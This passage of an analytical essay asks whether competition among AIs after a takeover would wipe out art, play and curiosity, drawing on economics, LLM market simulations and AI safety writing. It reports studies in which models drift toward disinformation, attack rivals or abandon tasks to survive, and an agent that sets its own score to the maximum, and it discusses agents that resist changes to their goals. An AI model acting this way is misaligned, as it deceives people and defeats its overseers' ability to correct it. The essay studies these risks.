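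Becker's argument has the same weak points as Bostrom's. If every employer has the same prejudice, none has an advantage over the others. If customers share it, discriminating may bring in business. And an owner who is content with a lower profit can keep a firm running as long as its income covers its costs, just as a composer with secure control of a star could go on composing. Discrimination in hiring has lasted through many decades of competition, so either the competitive pressure against it is weak or something offsets that pressure.

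### Investors who are wrong or spend too much

Economists have studied selection among investors more precisely, mostly with mathematical models. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, and separately Alvaro Sandroni, found that if all investors are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, those with the most accurate beliefs eventually end up with nearly all the wealth, because investors with false beliefs make bad bets. Blume and Easley also showed that this result can fail when some bets are unavailable.

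Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, gave each investor a survival index that depends on accuracy, patience and aversion to risk. In the long run, only the investor with the lowest index survives. If two investors have the same attitude to risk, the comparison comes down to

$$I = \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2.$$

Here $\rho$ measures impatience, and $\delta$ is the investor's error about the economy's average growth rate, divided by the size of yearly fluctuations in growth. Large fluctuations make an error less costly because they make it harder to profit from knowing the true average.

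Suppose that growth fluctuates by 15% a year, about as much as a stock market, and that one investor's estimate of the average is off by one percentage point. Then $\delta$ is 1/15, and the error raises the index by about 0.0022. If investors have logarithmic utility, a common assumption about attitudes to risk, this investor's wealth would halve relative to an accurate rival's about every 310 years. Yan's calibrations also showed very slow selection, which the paper's abstract calls "excessively slow". The abstract adds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate the market.

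In the model, with logarithmic utility, $\rho$ is the fraction of wealth that an investor spends each year. Spending an extra 0.22% of wealth on music each year is therefore as harmful as being wrong about growth by one percentage point. If a pure competitor were wrong by five points, an investor with accurate beliefs could spend about 5.6% of its wealth on music every year and still keep up.

Selection acts on everything an agent does, so a drive can survive in an agent that is better than its rivals at something else. This would protect music only while the composer's advantage lasted, and capable AIs might soon correct errors as large as five points. Once errors are gone, the outcome in the model depends on how much each agent spends, which is Bostrom's concern. The model's main limit is that it describes how investors would gain and lose wealth if markets worked as assumed, and nobody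 has tested this by following real investors for 310 years.

### Language models in a market

Language models allow much faster experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a market in which all agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and new agents with mutated instructions replaced bankrupt ones. In two versions of the market, each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer to an arithmetic problem. One version fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced and didn't penalise mistakes. A third version had no money, and the researchers replaced two random agents in each round. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

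| Version of the market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing there rewarded mistakes. The model gets sums right more often when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less made more errors. By the end, some agents had inherited instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The loss of accuracy may have been a side effect of selection for another trait, as the loss of the tetra's eyes was if the *sonic hedgehog* explanation is right.

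Similarly, a population of AIs could lose a fondness for open questions because it tended to come with long deliberation, even if the fondness itself used almost no resources. Such links can also protect a drive. AIs with a taste for careful reasoning would have done well in the market that fined mistakes.

The version with random replacement shows the effect of copying without selection. Accuracy seemed to rise there too, perhaps because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to make them more thorough, although ten runs were too few to be sure. If it did, selection for short answers easily overcame that tendency.

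Selection was extremely strong in this experiment. The average agent in the token market started out spending about three times what it earned and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. In the last round, the average agent still spent 160 units for every 100 it earned. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drives that use 1% of an agent's income. Its conditions were much closer to those of AIs at subsistence than to those of AIs with a secure surplus.

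A population with so little variety could be fragile. If the token market had suddenly begun fining mistakes, its silent calculators would all have gone bankrupt together. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI copies that all face the same circumstances at once and don't know which of two objectives will be rewarded. The share of copies that take each of the two actions determines how fast the lineage grows and whether it dies out.

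Selection does not always reduce a population to one type. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users who ran AI assistants and copied the choices of users whose assistants did better. Each user's choice of model and of the assistant's attitude also had a 0.25% chance of being replaced at random. The population never settled completely on one combination and kept fluctuating around a typical mix.

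Such random change could preserve a drive that slows growth, at a low level. Suppose 0.25% of the AIs without a taste for music acquire it in each generation, and that the taste lowers their growth by 5%. Selection and random change would balance when about 5% of the population liked music. If the taste lowered growth by only 1%, about 25% would like it. But AIs that could copy themselves exactly might prevent these random changes, which would remove this source of music too.

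### A developer trains models to win

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and another language model played 20 different people who chose between two versions. The researchers then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers changed the models through this training, and no agent went bankrupt or left descendants. Another model checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

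Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation 1.7% of the time before training and 4.8% after training with comments. Like the simulated audiences, human participants preferred the trained model's writing, choosing its version in 520 of 925 comparisons of product descriptions by Llama.

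El and Zou interpret this as a trade-off between success and alignment. Their overall results fit that, but some of the details don't. Under one training method, Qwen's sales pitches became over 50% more likely to misrepresent the product but won hardly any more often. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method. So truthfulness didn't always make a model less competitive. In some cases, training may have weakened it only because nothing rewarded it.

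An AI that had taken power could make the same mistake with its successors. If it trained them to win contests for territory and checked nothing else, they might no longer care about music, even though caring about it would have used few resources. This would be a failure of training, which the AI could avoid by testing whether its successors still cared about music before putting them to work. Selection among rivals would be harder to avoid, because no single agent controls it.

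### Models that choose under scarcity

Other experiments put language models in danger and record what they do. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they had to gather energy or die. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All the reported rates are multiples of one sixth, so they probably come from only a few trials.

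In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always did so when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always fetched it on both paths. So some models, but not all, gave up an assigned goal to stay alive. This is relevant to whether AIs would drop their drives under pressure, although an AI may give up an assigned task more readily than something it values for its own sake.

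The experiment also produced what looks like costly curiosity. In a world with two rich patches of energy, agents running GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty. Agents running GPT-4o kept roaming, although moving used two units of energy and staying put used only one. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a drive to explore that doesn't depend on immediate need. The roaming could also be a habit picked up from text about explorers, or the result of a poor grasp of the situation. It didn't reduce the number of offspring, because the researchers capped the population at 60 and the agents had more energy than they could use. One would expect this result for a costly drive when growth has stopped and nobody can take an agent's surplus.

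The type of competition also affects how models behave. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compared a world in which agents could die with one in which all survived but only those that attracted mates reproduced. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive, but agents competing for mates never attacked. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so they presumably drew on human writing about fighting and courtship. AIs that had developed far from human examples might behave differently.

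### Support for the premises

The best-supported premise is that using resources on something useless leaves less for growth. Eyes use energy that a cave fish could use elsewhere, macaques that play more grow less, and long answers bankrupted agents in the token market. But a trait that uses a lot of resources may bring in even more, as the electric fish and perhaps the brown bears show, so measuring only what it uses is not enough.

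The premises that agents differ in their spending and pass the differences on have weaker support. Fish inherit their eyes, but AIs in the market experiment inherited differences only because its designers had built inheritance into it. The time competition needs to take effect ranges from 25 rounds when most agents face bankruptcy to many centuries for investors with slightly wrong beliefs. Early observations could mislead in either direction. Lo and Zhao warn that how well AIs treat humans shortly after control ends may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains, and the same could be true of how much AIs play.

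The remaining premises are that several independent agents survive the takeover and that nothing limits how they may compete. None of these studies can test either premise, because the number of competitors and what they could do were already fixed in each case, either naturally or by the researchers.

The studies also don't test agents that can foresee selection and plan around it. Cave fish could not decide to keep their eyes. The agents in the token market had no memory and didn't know they could go bankrupt. GPT-4o could see that it was about to starve, but had no reason to think about which kinds of agent would exist a thousand generations later. Yan's investors plan their spending, but they care about their consumption, not their share of the world's wealth. An AI that understood the whole process could stop composing until its rivals were no longer a threat, or offer them an agreement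 that let everyone keep composing.

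## Drives that pay for themselves

The argument's fourth premise, that art, play and inquiry are a handicap, is easy to accept for music that nobody hears but less so for inquiry, because an AI that never investigated anything would soon lose to rivals that did. Competition will not remove a drive that brings in as many resources as it uses, and some researchers think much of what humans value meets that condition.

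### An AI that explores too much

Suppose two AIs, one calculating and one curious, are looking for metal in asteroids. Surveying an asteroid uses 3 units of resources, and a find is worth 100. The calculating AI surveys an asteroid only if the chance of a find is at least 3%, because below that it expects to lose resources. The curious AI makes the same estimates but enjoys surveying enough to give up one unit of resources for each survey, so it surveys every asteroid with at least a 2% chance.

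The two AIs differ only about asteroids with a chance between 2% and 3%. Even on those, the curious AI can expect to get back between two and three units for every three it uses.

To see how much this matters over a long contest, suppose that both AIs start with the most promising asteroids, so returns fall as they survey more. Let an AI that spends a share $e$ of its basic output on surveys grow at the rate

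$$g(e) = r\left(1 - e + 2\sqrt{0.1\,e}\right),$$

where $r$ is its growth rate if it never explores and the square-root term is what the finds add. Growth is fastest when $e$ is 10%, where the last unit spent brings back exactly one unit. The calculating AI stops there. The curious AI continues until a unit brings back only two thirds of a unit, which happens at 22.5%.

The table shows how various AIs would do against the calculating AI if they started level with it and the calculating AI then doubled 120 times, roughly the most that reachable matter allows.

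| Share of output spent on surveys | Growth compared with never exploring | Final share of the two AIs' total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | 0.05% |
| 10% (calculating AI) | 10% faster | 50% |
| 11% | 9.98% faster | 49.5% |
| 15% | 9.5% faster | 41% |
| 22.5% (curious AI) | 7.5% faster | 13% |
| 40% | the same | 0.05% |

In this model, never exploring is as bad as exploring four times the best amount. The curious AI loses ground, ending up with 13%, but it would have ended up with about 0.008% if it had spent the extra 12.5% of its output on music. The exact figures depend on the curve, but with any smooth curve, the disadvantage near the best level grows roughly with the square of the excess, so halving the excess cuts the disadvantage to about a quarter. Selection therefore has almost no effect on a small excess, though it acts strongly against a large one.

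An AI that loves exploring could be as competitive as one that explores only when it calculates that exploring is useful, provided that its love led it to explore about the right amount. Only the exploration beyond that amount would be a handicap, as with the war games that an AI plays for fun.

### Millidge's case for useful drives

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argued that competition produced many of the drives people would hate to lose. The argument, first given as a talk in San Diego in December 2025, responds to "Meditations on Moloch" and the fear that AIs under Malthusian pressure would all become the same maximiser of resources and copies. Humans evolved under such pressure, yet they play and make friends. Millidge reasons that a model in which this pressure eliminates such behaviour must therefore be wrong somewhere.

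Millidge suggests a use for each drive. Animals that learn from reward have to try things whose value they don't know, and play and curiosity push them to do it. Affection is useful because friends help each other in trouble. Anger makes people punish cheats. Envy turns people against anyone who is becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and societies teach the habits that sustain cooperation, giving them names such as honour, justice and kindness.

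Alexander's essay describes slack, or freedom from competitive pressure, as a condition that lets agents pursue what they value. Millidge is less hopeful because traits drift without selection, and most random changes lead to strange results that nobody values. In the asteroid example, a secure surplus would let the curious AI keep surveying barren rocks, but after enough imperfect copying, its descendants might only want to count them.

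The human case shows that competition can produce such drives, at least in animals that cannot copy what their parents know, but not that it would produce them again. One commenter on the talk suggested that evolution could have made tool-using omnivores with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. The meerkat and bear studies showed that it is still unsettled whether play gives even animals a net advantage. Millidge's list of drives does not include art.

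### Why competition can preserve variety

Millidge also doubts that competition leaves only one type of agent. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's growth rate depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Carlsmith similarly argues that competitors have no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

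Exploration could easily work this way. Suppose some AIs survey asteroids and others wait and copy the surveyors' maps. If hardly anyone surveys, there are few maps to copy and surveying pays well. If nearly everyone surveys, copying pays better. Let the surveyors' growth advantage be

$$2\% - 10\% \times x,$$

where $x$ is the surveyors' share of the population. The advantage is zero when surveyors make up 20%, and selection moves the population back towards that level from either side.

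Suppose that all the surveyors are curious and that their excess surveys lower their growth by one percentage point. Their equilibrium share then falls to 10%, but they do not die out. They would die out if a calculating surveyor appeared, because it would make the same useful maps and grow one point faster. Surveyors would then recover to a 20% share, and none of them would be curious. Frequency-dependent selection therefore preserves an occupation, but it preserves the enjoyment of that occupation only if no competitor can do the same useful work without the excess.

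The curious AI might still have an advantage if all the calculating AIs made the same mistake. If they all underestimated how much metal a certain type of asteroid contained, an AI that surveyed those asteroids for fun would find metal its rivals had missed. The advantage would last only until they noticed and corrected their estimates.

### Conditions for cooperative drives

Millidge lists six conditions under which competition leads agents to cooperate and to develop values that support cooperation. The agents have roughly equal power, and both can gain from dealing with each other. Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it. They remember past dealings, communicate well, and have limited computing power.

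Advanced AIs would probably meet the conditions about memory and communication better than humans do. Millidge notes that people forget a wrong done to them 60 years ago, but an AI wouldn't have to. AIs might also send each other their internal states directly instead of putting them into words.

A standard model from game theory shows why memory and repeated dealings matter. Suppose two AIs exchange maps of asteroids. An honest exchange is worth 3 units to each. An AI that sends a false map and receives a true one gets 5, and if both cheat, each gets 1. After each exchange there is a chance $w$ that they will deal again, and an AI that has been the victim of a cheat never deals honestly with that partner again. Honesty then pays better than cheating if

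$$\frac{3}{1-w} > 5 + \frac{w}{1-w},$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above one half. AIs that expected to be neighbours for millions of years would easily pass this test.

The condition of roughly equal power is less certain. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge explains that one AI can pull far ahead if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. He leans weakly towards thinking this won't happen. Even the strongest AI may be weaker than all the others combined, and would then still need allies. The chance of mutual gain depends on what the AIs want. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other than humans do, because humans want many different things.

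Millidge's case is weakest on the conditions about cheating and computing power. If AIs can read each other's minds, cheating may become impossible. That would make cooperation easy, but anger at cheats would no longer have a use. When computing power is limited, a rule such as "don't steal" saves people from working out the consequences of each theft. An AI that could easily work them out every time might cooperate just as reliably without valuing cooperation in itself. So the abilities that would make AIs good at cooperating might also remove the need for the drives that make humans cooperate. Millidge raises both possibilities himself, and also that AIs might merge.

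### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on Millidge's talk that he doubts affection, play or curiosity would be the best available strategies in a world of advanced AIs. One reason is that an AI that acquires more computer chips can fill them with copies of itself, which then acquire more. The other is that a sufficiently capable AI can simply be strategic.

Byrnes argues that Millidge's account of values as shortcuts confuses two distinctions. One is between valuing friendship for its own sake and being friendly to get something else. The other is between acting out of habit and working out each time what would help. A shortcut is a habit that serves some other goal, and people drop such habits easily. As a child, Byrnes learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as it no longer helped. Someone who puts on high heels immediately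 gives up a way of walking they have used for decades. Dropping a habit like this takes no unusual intelligence, so limited computing power would do little to preserve cooperative or curious behaviour once it stopped being useful.

In the map-trading example, a calculating AI deals honestly while $w$ is above one half. If it learns that its partner is about to leave for a distant galaxy, $w$ falls to nearly zero and it sends a false map. An AI that was honest out of habit might take slightly longer to think of cheating. Byrnes doesn't value either kind of cooperation in itself. He thinks real friendship means caring about the friend for their own sake, and that built-in drives like this are far more robust than habits.

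The same applies to exploration. Suppose most asteroids now have reliable maps, so the best amount to spend on surveys falls from 10% of output to 1%. The calculating AI cuts its spending at once. An AI with a fixed appetite would keep spending 10% and finish with about 2% of the total after 120 doublings. The curious AI in the example weighs its pleasure against the resources it gives up, so it would cut back to 2.25% and finish with 45%. A taste for inquiry is therefore much less of a handicap if the agent cuts back when inquiry becomes less useful.

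Byrnes compares parts of the talk to an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky attributed to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI that wanted to compress its sensory data better would do science and create art. Yudkowsky objected that it could do far better by building devices that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing. Science is better than doing nothing by this measure, but it is far from the best option. Similarly, play may be a better way to learn than never trying anything new, but worse than a method that uses fewer resources.

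Another objection to the talk was that no natural force, including competition and slack, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always. He still thinks cooperation may be a common outcome, but grants that it need not include humans or match the values we think of as good. This large concession leaves him with good reason to expect some useful behaviour among competing AIs, but much less reason to expect them to value it for its own sake.

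### Exploring without curiosity

Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes between behaving curiously, having a drive that causes such behaviour, and valuing curiosity as an end. An effective AI has to investigate things that surprise it, which requires only the behaviour.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a mind could manage without feeling curious. It could estimate how useful new information would be and compare this with the resources needed to get it, as the calculating AI does with its 3% rule. It could also allow for discoveries whose value nobody can foresee, such as treasure found by someone who dug up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity. An AI could learn from past cases how often odd patches are worth digging up, and set aside some effort for them. Human curiosity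 tracks usefulness poorly by comparison. People long enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, while students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

According to the page, a superintelligence would most likely rely on calculation, though it might use another method, and even an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace the drive with calculation. Whether it would do so depends on whether it values the drive or merely has it. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to keep its curiosity as the composer has to keep its taste for music. It might calculate which surveys were useful and still make a few more for pleasure.

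Gwern, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, goes further and doubts that AIs would need even the behaviour. A kitten has to learn through play because it can't be given an adult cat's trained brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of an expert's skills and adjust to its new body within minutes. Curiosity is useful only if the world is unpredictable enough to reward learning and the animal lives long enough to use what it learns. A population of AIs that pooled its experience could explore without any curious members. Each AI could commit itself to one theory of the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others could learn from the result. For example, a fleet of probes without curiosity could search the asteroids widely for metal, with each probe certain that it already knew where the metal was.

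These arguments concern what a fully developed AI needs. A commenter on Soares's post objects that an AI has to become capable before it can plan its exploration, and that curiosity drives are a very effective way to make it capable because they let it improve through free self-play. If that is right, the AIs that took power might well still have such drives from training. Selection would then act against any curiosity beyond what was useful, but as the table showed, it would take a very long time to remove a small excess.

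### Displays of strength

Music and dance are harder to explain as exploration. Bostrom considered another way they might be useful, as displays that take a lot of resources to produce. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it gives peahens reliable information about his health. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller says that sexual ornaments in general are demanding to grow, maintain and display so that they can be reliable signs of fitness.

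AIs could use displays of strength to deter attackers. Suppose that looking strong saves an AI 3 units by discouraging an attack. Sending probes to asteroids that everyone knows are barren would lose a strong AI 1 unit, but a weak AI, which is short of everything, would lose the equivalent of 5. Only the strong AI gains by sending the probes, so its rivals can take them as evidence of strength. The curious AI's otherwise useless surveys might then save it at least as much as they use up, so selection would not remove them.

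Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which AIs that copy themselves don't need. This weakens the comparison with peacocks, but not the case for deterrence. Bostrom himself cites a description of moon landings as part of a prestige contest between nations, an example of display that has nothing to do with attracting mates.

His more serious objection is that an audit could replace a display and use fewer resources. Professional lenders look at bank statements more than at a borrower's suit or watch. If an auditor could inspect an AI's reserves for a tenth of a unit, the strong AI would save nine tenths of a unit by hiring the auditor instead of sending probes. This objection becomes stronger the more easily AIs can read one another's minds. But an AI that feared attack might not want an auditor to see where its defences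 were weak, so displays seem most likely to survive between rivals that trust neither each other nor any auditor.

Bostrom also points out that displays may have no worth in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth. Qualia Computing's *An Infinite Variety of Waste* (2019) explains that such displays can take almost any form because sexual selection depends much more on how much is wasted than on what is wasted. Burning fuel would therefore work as well as a symphony. But if an AI that already likes music has to waste resources to look strong, it can waste them on an orchestra and be no worse off than a rival that burns fuel.

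### Whether efficient workers would enjoy their work

An AI could also lose all its leisure and still enjoy its work. If surveying asteroids is useful, an AI that surveys them constantly and enjoys it has a better life than one that does the same work in misery. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether competition among emulations (uploads) would favour enjoyment or misery.

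He warns against imagining how we would feel in the workers' place. Moods would be easy to adjust in software, so owners who sought the highest return would give their workers whichever moods were most productive. In present-day surveys, most people worldwide describe themselves as quite or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but this offers little guidance because moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit software.

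Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal that a person was healthy and had good prospects. If so, humans might be more cheerful than their work requires, and the surplus could disappear if nobody needed the signal. Cheerful workers might also waste more energy or be too fond of creative leaps, while anxious ones concentrated on avoiding mistakes. But joyful eagerness might be the most productive state for most jobs. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is true.

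If the curious AI in the asteroid example limited its surveys to those that gained more resources than they used, its enjoyment would be a disadvantage only if producing the feeling used extra resources or distracted it. Otherwise, there would be little selection pressure to remove the pleasure or to keep it. Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain might disappear among later AIs, because such rewards may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial mind. These AIs might not even be conscious. In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, an AI that loves its work may keep joy and inquiry, but it still has no time for games, or for art that brings no return.

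### What a world of power-maximisers would contain

If competition removed everything that didn't help agents compete, the survivors might be the locust-like agents that Carlsmith describes. He thinks their world may be less bleak than the usual picture of mindless grey goo suggests. To spread across galaxies and defeat intelligent rivals, they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent, so their world would contain a great deal of learning. It might also be less monotonous than a universe of paperclips, since competitors could keep adapting to one another as species do in an ecosystem.

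How many other good things survived would depend on how closely they are linked to power. Carlsmith thinks consciousness has a reasonable chance, because it might come with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts, and successful competitors would probably need to do both. He is less confident about pleasure. Some people think beauty follows from good function, as it seems to in a gazelle, but Carlsmith finds missiles not that beautiful and factories only okay. Cooperation may be useful among equals, but it offers little protection to the weak.

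Carlsmith worries more generally that two things that usually occur together tend to stop doing so when strong optimisation targets only one of them. In the asteroid belt, for example, every rock with more than a 3% chance of metal is worth surveying for both curiosity and profit, so a power-maximiser would survey those rocks as eagerly as the curious AI. But it would never study a dead star just because the star was strange. Over time, selection might even favour agents that valued useful knowledge for its own sake, since Carlsmith suspects that valuing the means to power for their own sake can be an advantage. Those agents would be sincerely curious, but only about subjects that helped them grow.

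Carlsmith compares such a world to nature today, which has good and bad sides and a lot of conflict. He thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be really bad.

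## Competing now and spending later

An AI that loves music could put everything into growth and defence while its rivals are dangerous, as a pure competitor does, and make music once nobody can take its resources away. This postponement is the main reply to Bostrom's argument. If every AI that valued art, play or inquiry postponed its spending, none would fall behind because of its values. The argument's second premise, that agents differ in how much they spend on such things during the competition, would then be false.

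The universe would contain very little art until the race ended, but that might not matter much, because the race could be short compared with the time left afterward. At the 20-year doubling time of human-made mass, 120 doublings would take 2,400 years, while the smallest stars may burn for trillions of years.

### Christiano's case for patience

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) asked whether natural selection will make the future selfish. He imagined one agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The benevolent agent would be foolish to start making people happy while its rival spread everywhere. It would do better to gather resources just as eagerly, or join with others to stop the rival, and spend its share later. (Carl Shulman made a similar argument about settling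 space.) Christiano argued that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, acquire resources and defend them, so selection would not favour selfish long-run goals over generous ones.

Animals and people don't seem to compete now so that they can spend later on what they value, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals don't plan from distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them short-term drives that happened to have that effect. People plan further ahead, but they don't pass on their values reliably. Their children develop values of their own, and a charitable foundation that expands has to hire staff, so its values slowly drift towards those of the people it can recruit. An AI might escape both limits, because it could plan over very long periods and choose what its successors value.

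Christiano thinks selection among such agents favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, as in Yan's model. People who care about what government looks like in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it, instead of trying to win today. The most influential agents in a thousand years would be those that already care about what happens that far ahead.

This is more reassuring for some drives than for others. Christiano expects that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually die out and that preferences about society over the longest periods will dominate. An AI that wants the universe to contain music could do well in such a contest, unlike one that wants to enjoy composing this afternoon.

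One commenter doubted that planners with stable values would be efficient enough to survive against other kinds of minds. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. This exception is plausible because a takeover is roughly that kind of victory.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

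In a 2019 essay, Christiano named a related idea after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. It can be used to prove, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, because an extra move never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Christiano asked whether humans with AI helpers could compete with AIs that had other goals. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that an agent can copy any rival's way of gaining resources, so its values put it at no disadvantage. For example, a composer and a paperclip maximiser would build the same probes and defences, and would differ only in what they finally did with their galaxies. A composer that started with 30% of all resources could expect to keep about 30%. This kind of reasoning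 is a proof in noughts and crosses, but it is only an assumption in a struggle for resources, and Christiano discussed many ways it might fail.

Few agents would care only about the distant future. Christiano has suggested that an agent's near-term preferences would put it at a one-time disadvantage but wouldn't fundamentally change the competition. That is right if the agent sets aside a fixed amount, such as enough to fund one orchestra, but an AI that spends a fixed share of its income on music falls further behind each time its competitors' wealth doubles.

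### Goals that can wait and appetites that cannot

Postponement works for a goal about the long run, where it doesn't matter when the agent achieves it. But an agent must satisfy an appetite again and again, and art in the next century won't satisfy its appetite for art today.

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. The patient composer wants as much music as possible in total, and invests everything until the race ends. The daily composer has to make music every day, and spends 5% of its output on it. By the time the patient composer has doubled 120 times, the daily composer has one sixty-fourth as much. It has had its music along the way, but not much of it. With $c$ as the share of output spent on music, $r$ as the growth rate and $M$ as the composer's holdings, the resources used for music during the race add up to

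$$\int_0^T c\,r\,M\,dt = \frac{c}{1-c}\,(M_T - M_0).$$

When $c$ is 5%, this is about 5.3% of what the daily composer holds at the end. If both AIs then turned everything into music, the patient composer would make about 61 times as much in total. In any exponential race, most of the music comes from the resources left at the end, so an AI that cares about the total amount of music has a strong reason to wait.

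Many agents would fall somewhere between these two. Their choice depends on how much the timing of an outcome changes its worth to them, which *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls temporal preference. If an AI's resources double every year, waiting a year lets it make twice as much music. An AI that values next year's music at 60% of this year's would wait, because twice 60% is more than 100%, but one that values it at 40% would not. When growth is slow, waiting takes far more patience. If resources double only every 20 years, an AI would wait only if it valued next year's music at about 97% of this year's or more.

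Today's language models are not consistently patient or impatient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait as the larger sum grows or the delay shrinks, but most of the models didn't. The sums were under $100, so these choices are weak evidence of how an AI would use the resources of a galaxy, but they give no reason to assume that AIs will be patient by default.

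### Whether the daily composer would rewrite itself

An AI that composes music every day and can edit its own code might make itself willing to put off composing. Whether it would want to make that change depends on why it composes every day.

Perhaps the AI wants as many days with music as possible, and counts every day equally. Suppose the race lasts a thousand days and a million days of peace follow. If composing during the race raises its chance of destruction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it can expect more days with music by waiting until peace to compose. This AI doesn't need to rewrite anything, because its goal was about the long run from the start, even though it looked like an appetite.

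An AI that really cares only about today's music would refuse to become patient, because it would lose today's music in return for later music that it doesn't care about. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argued that under some usual assumptions, agents given the chance to modify their goals will not do so. He showed that an agent that foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current goals has at least one best plan that leaves those goals alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved the stronger result that all of such an agent's best plans in effect do so.

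The answer changes again if the appetite conflicts with the AI's own goals. Suppose training has left an AI with a compulsion to compose every day, but on reflection it wants a galaxy full of art. The compulsion wastes resources that could serve that goal, so the AI would remove it if it could do so safely. It might worry that removing the compulsion would also damage the goal. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" for such cases, in which an agent gives a trusted party the power to reverse a change that its earlier self would not have approved. A software mind could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as the trusted party.

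Everitt and colleagues also describe a flawed design, in which an agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then. Such an agent can succeed by adopting an easier goal. In their example, a chess-playing AI finds a bug in its interface and permanently sets its own score to the maximum. An AI composer built this way could rewrite itself to be perfectly satisfied with silence, and its music would disappear even without competition.

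Training seems most likely to produce appetites, such as a pull towards the unfamiliar or a taste for play that grew out of practice. Appetites make an agent act now and include no plan for the distant future. Human love of music is mostly like this too, since few people would give up all the music in their lives so that there could be more in a thousand years. AIs might come to value such tastes as long-run goals when they thought about them, but postponement would protect only the tastes that became such goals.

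### When an agent cannot copy its rivals

Even a patient agent may find that it can't use the methods that win. Carlsmith lists several reasons, starting with moral constraints. If the composer refuses to lie or steal, it has fewer options than a rival that will do both. The winning methods may also do harm. If the fastest way to grow is to run billions of miserable workers, a paperclip maximiser loses nothing by doing so. An AI that values joyful play would be creating the opposite of what it wants, and later play would not undo the misery. Inquiry has a similar problem when its object is irreplaceable, because an AI can't study a strange moon after melting it down for metal.

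Some agents are also vulnerable because they have someone to protect. Carlsmith's example is an agent that has to keep frail biological humans alive, and the same would apply to an AI that cared about its existing musicians. An AI that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks that prevent value drift. A reckless AI might gain ground by acting while a more careful one was still considering whether its plan was a mistake. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

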